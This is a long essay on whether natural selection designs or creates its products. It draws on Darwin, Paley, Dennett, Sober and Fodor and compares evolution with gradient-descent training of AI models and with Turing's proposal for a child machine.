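# Does evolution design or surprise its own products? What the comparison with AI development shows

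## Natural selection, AI training and the question

Natural selection is the change that occurs in a population because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. It involves no plan or foresight, yet it accounts for eyes, wings and brains, which look engineered. Humans, who are among its products, now study it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) work in a partly similar way. To create a language model, a program that produces text, they set up an automatic search that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. They do not write its abilities line by line, and they discover only afterwards much of what it can do.

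The mathematician Alan Turing compared natural selection with AI training in 1950, before today's AI systems existed. How much the comparison can show depends on what each process does, step by step, and on what people mean when they say that evolution designed something or that its results are surprising.

### How natural selection works

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin explained natural selection with an imaginary example. Wolves are short of food, and their most plentiful prey is deer. Some wolves are swifter and slimmer than others, and swift parents tend to have swift cubs. Swift wolves catch more deer, so fewer of them starve and they leave more cubs. Swift wolves therefore make up a slightly larger share of the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

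The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced this argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals vary, offspring tend to inherit the variation, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Even small differences in the number of offspring can change a population. Suppose ten wolves in a thousand are swift, cubs always inherit their parents' speed, and a swift wolf leaves on average 10 per cent more surviving cubs than a slow one. The ratio of swift to slow wolves then grows by 10 per cent each generation, and after about 48 generations half the population is swift.

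Philosophers have found cases that don't fit the three conditions well. If two variants leave equally many offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the population will still evolve. A population can also meet every condition without changing, because it is at an equilibrium in which several variants coexist. These cases leave the explanation of the swift wolf intact, but they are a reason not to treat natural selection as sharply defined. Some biologists and philosophers also use the term only for one component of the cycle, the difference in reproductive success, and treat inheritance and mutation separately. Only the whole cycle, repeated many times, can explain an eye, and the whole cycle is the natural comparison for a training run.

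Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a variant in its environment. "Expected" here means averaged over possible outcomes, and nobody has to hold an expectation. If lightning kills the swiftest wolf before it breeds, its fitness was still high. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accordingly says that where variation causes differences in the ability to survive and reproduce, differences in reproduction will probably follow. Fitness also depends on the place. Darwin cited a report of two varieties of wolf in the Catskill Mountains, a light one that chased deer and a bulkier, short-legged one that more often attacked sheep, and neither build was fitter in general.

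People call this process blind in two senses. The first is that variants arise without regard to whether they will help. A shortage of slow prey does not make swift cubs more likely. Darwin compared variations to the broken rocks from which a builder makes a house, in a passage that his son Francis quoted in a note to Darwin's *The Autobiography* (1958). Nobody supposes that the rocks took their shapes for the builder's sake, and Darwin saw no better reason to think that anyone had "intentionally and specially guided" the variations out of which animals came. Mutations can still have physical causes, and some can be far more common than others. But because variants don't arise to meet a need, the process depends on what happens to turn up. "Unless profitable variations do occur," Darwin wrote in the *Origin*, "natural selection can do nothing."

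The second sense concerns what happens to variants once they exist. A variant spreads or dwindles according to its effects on the organisms that carry it now, not its usefulness to some later design. If an eye began as a patch of light-sensitive tissue, the patch and each later improvement needed to bring some advantage of their own to spread. Nothing in the process steers a population away from a dead end, and gene pools can evolve to extinction, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*.

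Breeding shows that one of the two kinds of blindness can exist without the other. A pigeon fancier has to wait for a useful variation to appear, but he can keep a bird because of what he hopes its descendants will look like. Darwin also described breeders who deliberately kept their best dogs and so changed the breed without intending or foreseeing it.

A blind search uses no foresight about where its steps lead, but it need not be purely random. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) describes natural selection as "the non-chance retention of chance mutations". It proposes measuring how much such a process achieves by ranking all possible results from worst to best and finding what fraction are at least as good as the actual one. A process that reaches a one-in-a-million result has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation, because halving a million possibilities twenty times leaves about one. By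 this measure, a search without foresight can be very powerful. Yudkowsky still calls evolution stupid, because it uses more time and material than human engineers do.

### How developers train AI systems

Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start of training, the parameters are largely random and the model's outputs are useless.

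In gradient descent, a training program feeds the model a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what the trainers score as right. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if only that parameter changed slightly. It shifts all the parameters a small distance in the direction that locally reduces the loss, then repeats with another batch.

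A model that multiplies its input by a single parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. The correct output for an input of 2 is 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If the parameter starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is −16, so the loss falls as the parameter rises. With a step size of 0.05, the parameter rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes the parameter to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring the parameter closer to 3, though nobody put that number into the program. Anyone could have worked out the answer beforehand in this example, but nobody can do so for a model with billions of parameters.

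AI training has random elements, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A random seed is a number that fixes these elements, so developers can repeat a run or vary it by changing only the seed.

Gradient descent is blind in only one of the two senses. Before making a small change, the program calculates which one should lower the loss. But the calculation is local, so it does not account for where later steps will lead or whether a temporary rise in the loss would allow a better result.

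Developers of language models generally train them in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. This produces a general text predictor with knowledge and skills that its developers never listed as targets. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers or carries out tasks, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. Training then updates the parameters to make the kinds of output that scored well more probable.

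### From Paley's watch to Turing's child machine

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley argued that a mechanism suited to a purpose must have had a maker. He imagined finding a watch on a heath. A stone might have lain there forever, for all he knew, but the watch has a spring, a chain and wheels that together turn a pointer at an even rate, and it would not tell the time if its parts were shaped or arranged differently. Paley held that the conclusion stands even if the finder has never seen anyone make a watch, if the watch sometimes goes wrong, or if some of its parts have no known use. He then compared the eye to a telescope. A fish's lens is rounder than a land animal's, as it must be to focus light entering the eye from water, and he asked what more an instrument-maker could have done to show his purpose.

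Paley even considered reproduction. If the watch turned out to contain machinery that builds another watch like itself, he argued, the finder should only admire the maker more. The first watch causes the second in the way a stream grinds corn, by driving a mill that somebody else built. Nor did Paley think a longer line of ancestors would explain the design, since every watch in the line shows the same contrivance, and there cannot be "design without a designer".

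The weak point in Paley's argument is the phrase "like itself". His watches copy themselves but do not vary, and none leaves more copies than another because it keeps better time. If watches did both, their ancestors would no longer have to show the same contrivance all the way back. In the same way, an eye can be traced back to a light-sensitive patch, with each stage needing less explanation than the one that came after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) calls Darwin's theory the first, and still the only, scientific alternative to the argument from design. Darwin had once found Paley's argument conclusive, but in his *Autobiography* he wrote that it fails now that natural selection is known. He wrote that the hinge of a bivalve shell no longer requires an intelligent maker, as the hinge of a door does, and that variation and selection involve no more design than the course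 of the wind.

Turing treated natural selection as a method of search. In a report written in 1948, he described a "genetical or evolutionary search" for combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine to pass for a human being in written conversation. He guessed that this would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

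Turing expected nobody to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent judge need not wait for it. The experimenter also does not depend on random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. Turing was thus proposing to remove the first kind of blindness and at least reduce the second.

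Turing's account of educating a machine anticipates reinforcement learning. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. The number of rewards and punishments limits how much a pupil can learn from them alone, so he thought the teacher also needed other ways to communicate. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside the machine but still able to predict some of its behaviour, much like developers of large neural networks.

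Turing's comparison differs somewhat from the one people usually draw today. He compared evolution to a first stage in which an experimenter redesigns the child machine, and treated education as a second stage. Researchers who try out different network designs are doing roughly what he described. Many later writers instead compare natural selection to gradient descent, which would belong to Turing's second stage. The choice matters because an experimenter has a mind, and nobody has shown that gradient descent does.

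### Several questions in one

Whether natural selection designs anything depends partly on what "design" means. The bivalve's hinge has a design if the word means an arrangement of parts that performs a function. Paley assumed that design requires someone who intended the function, and by that definition Darwin's explanation leaves no design. Darwin's own language is ambiguous. In the *Origin* he wrote that nature's productions bear "the stamp of far higher workmanship" than those of human breeders.

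Creating is different from designing. An architect can design a house that nobody builds, and a person who knocks over a pot of paint can make a pattern without designing it. So someone could deny that selection designs and still hold that it creates, because eyes didn't exist until selection had operated for a long time. A critic could reply that selection only sorts what mutation supplies, and Darwin's remark about profitable variations gives that reply some support.

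Surprise requires a failed expectation, and therefore someone or something that held it. People have expectations about evolution and are often wrong. Darwin warned that selection on one part of an organism brings about changes in other parts, "often of the most unexpected nature", where the expectation is the naturalist's. It is much less clear whether organisms can surprise natural selection, since selection would have to be able to expect things. Turing, answering the old objection that machines never surprise anyone, remarked that finding a thing surprising itself takes a "creative mental act".

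Whether an answer about evolution also applies to AI developers depends on the reason for it. If selection cannot design its products or be wrong about them because it has no mind, that reason does not rule out developers doing either, since they have aims, choose the loss and forecast what training will produce. If evolution's results are hard to foresee because of how large searches behave, developers may be no better at predicting the results of training than a naturalist is at predicting those of evolution, even though developers have aims. Yudkowsky, who has often compared evolution with AI, wrote that his own comparisons are "at best good for qualitative predictions".

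## The view that natural selection is a designer

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Paley that an eye, like a watch, takes a great deal of work to produce, and denied only that a mind had to do the work. He argued that natural selection could do it instead, so biologists who speak of the design of an eye can mean the word literally.

### Design as accumulated work

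Dennett considered a living thing, or any part or product of one, to be designed if its organisation helps it resist the general tendency towards disorder. Producing such organisation takes work, which an engineer does through drawings, tests and failed prototypes. Natural selection has no drawings, but it can spread the same work over very long periods, provided that each stage keeps what earlier stages achieved. Dennett imagined Darwin promising to produce design if given only order and time. By order he meant the regularities of physics, which have no purpose.

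Inheritance preserves what selection has already produced. A wolf cub slightly swifter than its parents inherits lungs, eyes and blood that took many millions of years to evolve, so these don't have to be invented again. Dennett generalized this into a rule that when a new designed thing appears, the simplest hypothesis is that most of its design was copied from earlier things.

Work alone can't be enough, though. The website Philosophy News objects, in a review of the chapter in which Dennett set this out, that rivers do a tremendous amount of work wearing away rock without creating anything that has a purpose. Dennett's definition offers an answer, since a canyon neither maintains itself against disorder nor leaves copies in which later improvements could build on earlier ones. The review's other objection, that Paley cared about purpose rather than effort, is harder to answer. A watch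 made in an instant would have proved Paley's point just as well. So Dennett also has to show that accumulated work can produce parts that are *for* something.

Dennett answered that organisms' parts have reasons that nobody ever had in mind. A polar bear has no predators to hide from, but its white coat helps it stalk seals, which could see a dark bear coming across the ice and escape. Neither the bear nor its ancestors knew this reason, and natural selection has no mind. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. It explains why the trait is there, even though nobody represented it while the trait was evolving, and a biologist who works it out has discovered something about the bear.

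As evidence, Dennett pointed to the many times biologists had puzzled over a trait that seemed badly designed and later found that they had underestimated the design. This record would be weaker evidence if biologists could think up a use for any trait, and the philosopher Bence Nanay notes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (2006) that critics have repeatedly accused Dennett of relying too heavily on adaptation. But for selection to count as a designer, only some traits need to have a reason, and the eye is hard to explain without one.

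The gap between selection and human designers may also be smaller than Paley supposed. Wilkins, in *What actually is design*, argues that successful human designs also come from past experience and trial, and that nobody can tell in advance which bold people are geniuses and which are the many who will fail. An engineer still has the large advantage that she can imagine a bad design and reject it without building it, whereas natural selection can eliminate a bad wolf only after it exists.

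### The phrase-matching program

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a small computer program he wrote to show how much a search gains by keeping its partial successes. The program has to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be one of the 26 capital letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. A program that typed strings at random would need about that many attempts on average. If it had typed ten million strings a second since the beginning of the universe, it would have tried fewer than 10²⁵.

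Dawkins's program also starts with a random string, but it then makes many copies of the string with occasional random errors. It compares every copy with the target line and copies the closest one to make the next generation. In three runs it reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

Dawkins didn't report how many copies the program made in each generation or how often it made errors. The biologist and computer scientist Wesley Elsberry reran the experiment in *The "Weasel" Saga*, on the blog Austringer. He used 250 copies per generation and gave each character a 1 in 27 chance of being replaced with a random symbol. His run took 41 generations and examined 10,250 strings, whereas a random search would need about 10³⁶ times as many.

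Elsberry also worked out what copying does by itself. Suppose that C of the L characters in the parent string are correct, that there are K symbols, and that μ is the chance of replacing any one character. The average change in the number of correct characters from parent to copy is then

μ(L − C)/K − μC(K − 1)/K.

The expression before the minus sign is the expected number of wrong characters that become right, and the one after it is the expected number of right characters that become wrong. With Elsberry's settings and a half-finished string of 14 correct characters, the result is about −0.48, so the average copy is about half a character worse than its parent. But about 1 copy in 87 keeps all 14 correct characters and gains at least one more, so a batch of 250 has roughly a 94 per cent chance of containing one. The string improves because the program picks the best copy, and without that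 step it would decay into gibberish.

The best-known objection to Dawkins's program is that it contains a target line that someone intelligent chose in advance, so it can't show what selection achieves without intelligence. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1* traces this objection to a 1998 article by the creationists Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland. TalkOrigins replies that Dawkins offered the program to demonstrate selection, not evolution as a whole, and that his purpose was to contrast cumulative selection with single-step selection.

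The objection is correct about the program but barely weakens the argument. Evolution has no distant target to compare a wolf with. Dawkins's program is closer to a breeder with a picture of the ideal dog, or to AI training, in which people choose how to score the outputs. Its success is therefore no evidence that nature will arrive at any particular result. But the arithmetic is the same wherever the score comes from. For Darwin's wolves, the supply of deer determines the score, and a population can keep partial successes without anybody comparing them with a plan. Researchers have since evolved populations of programs without a target phrase.

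The program also gives credit for every correct letter, a feature that is less obvious but matters more. If it rewarded only the complete line, a string with 27 correct letters would have no advantage over one with none, and selection could do nothing until chance had produced the whole line. Cumulative selection therefore needs useful intermediate stages, like those of the eye.

Dennett considered a case in which the intermediate stages seem to be useless. Animals of some species are born with differently wired brains. Only one wiring gives an animal a valuable skill, and all the others are about equally good, however close they are to it. Suppose the animals can rewire themselves during their lives by random trial, and stop when they hit on the skill. An animal born close to the right wiring has fewer changes to make, so it is more likely to find the skill in time to benefit from it. Selection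 can then favour being born close. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Philosophy News objects that Dennett gave no evidence that any species evolved this way. The objection is fair as a point about the history of actual species, but the example shows that a mindless process can sometimes create the useful intermediate stages on which selection depends.

### Does selection create or only remove?

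Someone can accept this arithmetic and still say that random errors supplied every letter of the line, while selection merely threw strings away. Darwin's friend Charles Lyell, the geologist, made a similar point in his journal in 1860. He wrote that natural selection combined only two of the three Hindu gods, Vishnu the preserver and Siva the destroyer, without Brahma the creator.

The historian and philosopher John Beatty traces this dispute from Darwin to the 1930s in *The Creativity of Natural Selection?* (2016). He identifies two claims that people make by calling selection "creative". One is that selection, rather than the arrival of a new variant, starts evolutionary change. The other is that selection is partly responsible for the variants it later acts on.

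Darwin's comparison of variations to broken rocks supports the claim that selection starts the process. The rocks may have lain at the foot of the cliff for thousands of years, and building begins when the builder arrives. Darwin had earlier allowed for a different start. The first edition of the *Origin* had a second story about wolves, in which change began when a wolf was born with a new taste in prey. He removed it from the fifth edition after a critical review by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. Darwin believed that offspring were a blend of their parents, so Jenkin could argue that a single new variant would be diluted away within a few generations. Darwin answered by supposing that a population always contains plenty of variation. As Beatty points out, this concession made selection more important, since it no longer depended on the right variant turning up.

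The German biologist August Weismann argued that selection helps to produce the variation it acts on. His example was a Japanese breed of cock with tail feathers six feet long. Breeders had developed these feathers gradually, rather than starting with a bird that suddenly appeared with them in an ordinary flock. They chose the cocks with the longest feathers, and the next generation varied around a longer average, so some of its members had longer feathers than any bird before them. Weismann concluded that selection was "actually competent to create new properties".

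Hugo de Vries and Thomas Hunt Morgan, early geneticists whom historians call mutationists, disagreed that natural selection is a designer. They pointed out that when breeders select for a trait, progress slows and eventually stops because the population has used up its useful genetic differences. Change resumes only when a new mutation occurs, and that mutation also gives the change its direction. "Natural selection is a sieve," de Vries wrote. "It creates nothing." *Causation, State Spaces, Evolvability, and Creativity in Evolution* (Pence 2023) describes a similar view, in which mutation is the creative force and selection is a "headsman", a term from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who removes harmful variants. Gould himself disagreed with this view and called the creativity of natural selection the essence of Darwinism.

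In an experiment relevant to this dispute, the geneticist William Castle took rats with a black hood on a white body and selectively bred them for larger or smaller hoods, until some rats were entirely black and others entirely white. At first he believed that selection had altered the gene for the hood. He later conceded that selection among existing variants of many genes was a better explanation.

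A simplified calculation shows how such selection can produce an animal that nobody has seen before. Suppose that ten genes affect the hood, that each has a dark variant carried by one rat in ten, and that rats inherit the variants independently. A rat with all ten will appear about once in ten billion births, which is effectively never. If selection makes each variant common enough that half the rats carry it, such a rat will appear about once in a thousand births, without any new mutation. Once every rat carries all ten, selection on these genes can go no further. Weismann was therefore right that selection can extend the range of animals that appear, but as the mutationists said, it does so by using up differences that only mutation can replenish.

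In the decades after Castle's work on rats, the biologists who combined genetics with Darwin's theory, in what they called the evolutionary synthesis, again argued that selection was creative. The second part of *The Creativity of Natural Selection?* (Beatty, 2019) extends the history to their critics, including a new generation of mutationists.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made the sceptical view more precise in 1984, with an argument that Nanay illustrates using a family tree. A mother has two offspring. One has a helpful new trait, and the other lacks it and dies young. The survivor has a daughter, who inherits the trait. The daughter has the trait because a mutation produced it in her parent and she inherited it. Her uncle's death had no influence on what she inherited. On Sober's view, selection explains why some individuals are missing and how common a trait is in the population,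 but not why any particular individual has the traits it has.

The philosopher Karen Neander replied in 1995 that this holds only when selection isn't cumulative. Nanay's example of non-cumulative selection is a pool of clay crystals. The fastest-growing crystal may crowd out all the others, but its structure doesn't change, so the competition doesn't explain that structure. Where changes build on one another, earlier selection affects which variants can arise next. In Elsberry's version of the phrase-matching program, a copy of a string with 27 correct characters has about 1 chance in 1,900 of being the complete line, while a copy of a typical random string has almost no chance. A copying error supplies the last character, as Sober's view implies, but it completes the line only because earlier rounds of selection had put the other 27 in place.

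Neander's reply is convincing for complicated traits, which need many changes in succession, but it doesn't refute all of Sober's argument. Given who the daughter's parents were and which genes they passed on, her uncle's fate still seems irrelevant. Nanay has argued elsewhere that it can matter when resources are limited, presumably because relatives then compete for food and one animal's death can affect which others are born. The claim that selection designs eyes doesn't depend on who is right, because Dennett needs selection to explain why there are animals with eyes at all, and Sober's point about individuals doesn't challenge that explanation.

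Mutation and selection also contribute different things to adaptation. Welch (2023), in *The Creativity of Natural Selection and the Creativity of Organisms*, observes that biologists invoke selection both to explain why adaptations look purposeful and to predict what their purposes will be. Other factors can speed up adaptation or make some outcomes more likely, and Welch is willing to call them creative too, but in a different sense. If mutations that darken fur were twice as common as mutations that lighten it, white bears might take longer to appear, but the difference in mutation rates wouldn't explain what a white coat is good for.

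### Human meaning and the robot's

Dennett drew a conclusion about minds from the claim that selection designs. A thought, a map and a shopping list are all about something, and philosophers call this property intentionality. The philosopher John Searle and others argued that computers don't really think. In their view, a computer's states are about prices or chess positions only because a programmer intended them to be, whereas a person's thoughts are about things without depending on anyone else's intentions.

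Dennett accepted that a computer's intentionality is second-hand, which the usual reply denies, but argued that human intentionality is second-hand too. A robot's internal signals mean what they do because of the job its builder gave them. He wrote in 1990 that signals from the human inner ear are about balance and acceleration only because of the part they play in keeping the body going, and natural selection gave them that part. A shopping list in the head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper. In each case, the meaning depends on the item's role in a larger scheme of purposes. For humans, that scheme goes back to genes, which Dennett called "the Unmeant Meaners". In his view, human thoughts have real meaning even though it is derived, so derived meaning can't be what disqualifies a robot.

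Nanay accepts that a programmer has a plan and natural selection has none, but he doesn't think this difference damages the argument. His first objection is that Dennett relies on selection to explain why people have minds that represent the world. Sober, who sees selection as a purely negative force, denies that it can explain this. Dennett's premise is therefore controversial but not necessarily false, and Nanay himself has sided with Neander on the question.

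Nanay's main objection is that "derived" means more than "partly explained by something else". His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour derives from his care. Calling a computer's meaning derived implies that the designer's work is enough to settle what the computer is supposed to do. Similarly, a corkscrew is for opening bottles because its maker designed it for that, even if it breaks or its owner can't use it. When corkscrews are mass-produced, the maker designs the type, and each corkscrew has its function because it belongs to that type.

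Selection would have to work similarly. It favoured ancestral hearts because they pumped blood, and a heart beating today is supposed to pump blood because it is the same type of thing. Nanay considers three answers to what makes it the same type, and rejects them all. The first is that both hearts have the function of pumping, which is circular because function is what the account was meant to explain. The second is shape, but a fish's heart differs from a mammal's, and a malformed heart is still a heart. The third is common descent, but an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian also share a line of descent, and they are different types of limb. Counting only recent ancestors would separate the limbs, but it would also separate the eagle's eye from the amphibian's, which are just as far apart in time and do belong to the same type. The only relevant difference is that selection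 went on favouring eyes for the same job and began to favour forelimbs for a new one. Nanay concludes that one has to mention function again to say what counts as recent.

It isn't clear that this circle is vicious. A biologist could establish what selection favoured in the eagle's ancestors without first deciding what any living eagle's wing is for, because that is a fact about the past. A defender of Dennett could therefore trace a line of descent, find the job for which selection most recently maintained the part, and call that job its function. If the objection worked, it would also count equally against the ordinary explanation of why hearts are for pumping. Both sides assume that selection can favour hearts for pumping and not for the sound they make, an assumption that the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied.

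Nanay claims only to have blocked one argument. He says he hasn't shown that computers can't think, or that their intentionality differs from ours. But he does show that Dennett needs an account of how a history of selection determines what a part of the mind is for, and that comparing selection with a programmer doesn't provide one.

His contrast also depends on the kind of computer. It fits a program whose author decided what each part should do. Nanay himself remarked in 2006 that some successful AI systems acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines, and the developers of today's language models choose a loss and a body of text without deciding what the model's parameters will represent. If a machine's parts get their meaning from a designer only when the designer's work settles what they are for, much of what happens inside a trained model may not get its meaning from the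 developers.

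## The view that designing and creating require aims

Biologists say that hearts evolved because they pump blood, and that the thumping sound is a by-product. Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour the pumping over the sound, because it has no mind. If he was right, selection designs nothing, since no part of an animal would be for one thing rather than another. Other critics accept that hearts are for pumping but hold that words such as "design" and "creative" still imply someone with an aim.

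### Selecting for one of two linked traits

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, imagined a grandmother who breeds zinnias for the market. The zinnias that sell best also have elaborate roots, but she chooses plants for their price and may know nothing about the roots. Her intention determines what she is selecting for and what she would do in other circumstances, so if plants with short roots sold best, she would breed those instead.

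Fodor asked what could determine which trait natural selection favoured when two traits occur together. A frog snaps at small dark specks in the air, and where it lives the specks are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at specks therefore eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. The claim that selection favoured frogs for catching flies depends on what frogs would do in other circumstances, such as where the specks are pellets. Fodor thought such a claim could be true only if whoever does the selecting had an intention, which nature lacks, or if there were a law about which traits succeed. He doubted that any such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends on everything around it. Being large, for example, helps some animals and harms others. He concluded that the theory of natural selection can't explain which traits organisms have.

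Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replied that Fodor had overlooked ordinary causation. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it do better on average than those without it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes them to do better. The heart's pumping and thumping both meet the first definition, but only pumping meets the second.

Sober illustrated the difference in 1984 with a child's toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy contains red, yellow and green balls and a stack of disks with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. The red balls are the largest and the green ones the smallest. When a child shakes the toy, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom. All the balls at the bottom are green, but they got there because they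 are small. We can tell this without knowing what the toymaker intended, because a large ball painted green would stay at the top.

Fodor himself discussed a version of the toy with round and square marbles. He accepted that it sorts them by shape, not by colour, and thought that the machine's structure made this true. Sober pointed out that Fodor had thereby conceded that something besides intentions and laws can settle what a process selects for, and that nature has mechanisms too. For the polar bear, these include snow, the bear's fur and the eyesight of seals.

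In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that what a sieve selects depends on its user. A cook sifting flour wants the smallest pieces, while a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees, and says he had stipulated that the balls are trying to reach the bottom. The toy sorts by size on either description. Nobody needs to make such a stipulation in nature, because the traits that spread are the ones that help their bearers survive and reproduce.

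Biologists can also test which of two linked traits matters. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that a drinker can find out whether the whisky or the ice makes him tipsy by leaving out one and then the other. Geneticists do the same when they disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both. In the letters pages of the *London Review of Books* (2007), the philosopher Tim Lewens suggested dyeing polar bears green. If they survived and bred as well as before, that would be evidence that selection had favoured the fur's warmth and that its whiteness came with it.

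If the green bears did worse, the experiment would not show whether selection favours being white or matching the snow. Lewens didn't think it had to, since a polar bear matches the snow by being white. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, writing on the same page, thought we could answer the question by looking at other animals. Ptarmigan and mountain hares change colour with the seasons, so matching the background helps in general, while whiteness helps only where the background is white. This seems right, and it shows that the facts that distinguish two linked traits may lie outside the population in which they are linked.

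Fodor could still say that each case has its own explanation and that no general theory covers them. Sober answers with a model of the sex ratio that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Suppose a population of 200 males and 100 females mates at random and produces 600 young. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males have 3 offspring on average and females have 6. If sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, a parent who produces only daughters will have twice as many grandchildren as one who produces the same number of sons. Selection will therefore favour producing daughters as long as males outnumber females. The model applies to any population that meets its conditions, and it implies what would happen if the numbers were different. Sober concedes that there is little to say about what all selected traits have in common, but a theory only has to describe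 kinds of circumstances in which selection favours particular traits.

Fodor's objection therefore fails against the claim that hearts are for pumping. It is stronger against his original target, the attempt to derive the content of thoughts from selection. Frogs get food from flies but not from pellets, so there was selection for catching flies. But this doesn't show that the frog's brain represents a fly rather than a dark speck.

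The toy only sorts balls that are already there, which limits its use in the dispute over whether selection merely removes variants. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, proposed replacing it with an animation in which balls copy themselves. In each generation, a blue ball adds two copies of itself and a red ball adds one, and no ball disappears. Starting from one of each, there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones after five generations. This is selection for being blue, without a sieve. The animation shows that selection needn't work by killing, though it doesn't explain where a new colour would come from.

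### Organisms and Mother Nature as agents

Biologists often write as if genes, animals or selection itself had strategies. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called such agential thinking "something of a trap". He allowed that it can be useful, but thought that it misleads people about foundational questions and that they find it hard to stop, even when they say they are speaking metaphorically. Dennett complained that he had expected the book to give many examples of biologists whom the habit had led astray, but found none. In *Agential thinking* (2021), Veit tries to strengthen Godfrey-Smith's case. He defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal, which is a stronger claim than saying that something has a function, as a heart does.

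In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating natural selection as one, under the name of Mother Nature. A wolf senses a deer and changes course when the deer does, so saying that the wolf wants the deer is a quick way to predict where it will run. Some biologists also claim that selection and physiology can't explain the agency of organisms. *Biological agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, rejects that claim and argues that feedback mechanisms, which themselves evolved by selection, explain the same behaviour better. Biologists can accept this criticism and still say that the wolf wants the deer, because a feedback mechanism is what makes that shorthand work.

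Mother Nature has no senses, and crediting her with beliefs explains nothing. A man's belief that a shop is open explains why he walks there even when it is closed. But suppose someone says that white coats spread among polar bears because Mother Nature believed they would help. White coats will spread if white bears leave more offspring and won't if they don't, whatever she believes. Fodor made a similar point by asking why nobody proposes a Granny Gravity, whose preferences explain how fast things fall.

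Self-sacrifice is an example of the kind Dennett asked for. Someone who pictures selection as an agent that wants groups to flourish will expect animals to sacrifice themselves whenever their group gains. Okasha told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, that Darwin saw the problem with this. A man who is ready to die for his tribe often leaves no children to inherit his courage, although a tribe with many such men may defeat its rivals. Selection within the tribe then works against sacrifice while selection between tribes favours it, so a single agent with a single goal is a poor picture of selection here. Early mathematical models suggested that selection within groups would usually be stronger, because individuals replace one another faster than groups do, but biologists have since become more open to selection between groups.

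Dennett can stop talking about Mother Nature without losing much, because his free-floating rationales don't depend on anyone having them in mind. Godfrey-Smith's warning applies when a writer also credits selection with things that only an agent could have, such as a plan for the light-sensitive patch that later became an eye.

### Whether "good design" is one property

In *The Problems of Biological Design* (2005), Lewens describes a common account of Darwin and Paley in which both men set out to explain the same property, the good design of eyes, camouflage and echolocation. On this account, Darwin explained it better, and only selection can explain it at all, so biologists can infer selection from good design, much as Paley inferred God.

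These cases probably don't all share a property that selection explains. An eye has many parts that work together, whereas a polar bear's camouflage needs only a colour. Other traits only help their owners breed. *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) mentions the kakapo, a New Zealand parrot. The male digs a bowl in the ground, maintains the tracks that lead to it, and booms all night to attract a female, usually without success. This doesn't help him survive, but it is adaptive where females choose mates this way. If "good design" means having many coordinated parts, the polar bear's white coat doesn't qualify, and if it means helping an animal survive, the booming doesn't. If it means whatever selection has favoured, all the cases qualify, but then it is true by definition that selection explains good design.

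Selection doesn't have to improve the population as a whole. Sober notes that the average number of offspring usually can't keep rising during selection, since food and space run out. Fitter variants still replace less fit ones.

In *Not by Design* (2009), the biologist John Reiss wanted to drop the idea of design from biology. The philosopher John Dupré, who had long thought that life doesn't look designed, wrote in his American Scientist review (2010) that the book gave the best explanation he had come across of why it doesn't. Reiss's central idea comes from the French naturalist Georges Cuvier. Every organism has conditions for existence, the features without which it couldn't live. Any organism that exists must already meet these conditions, so it is already adapted. In Reiss's view, biologists are wrong to imagine a niche as a target that exists apart from the organism. He thought Darwin's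 comparison with breeders encouraged this mistake, because breeders do select with a target in mind.

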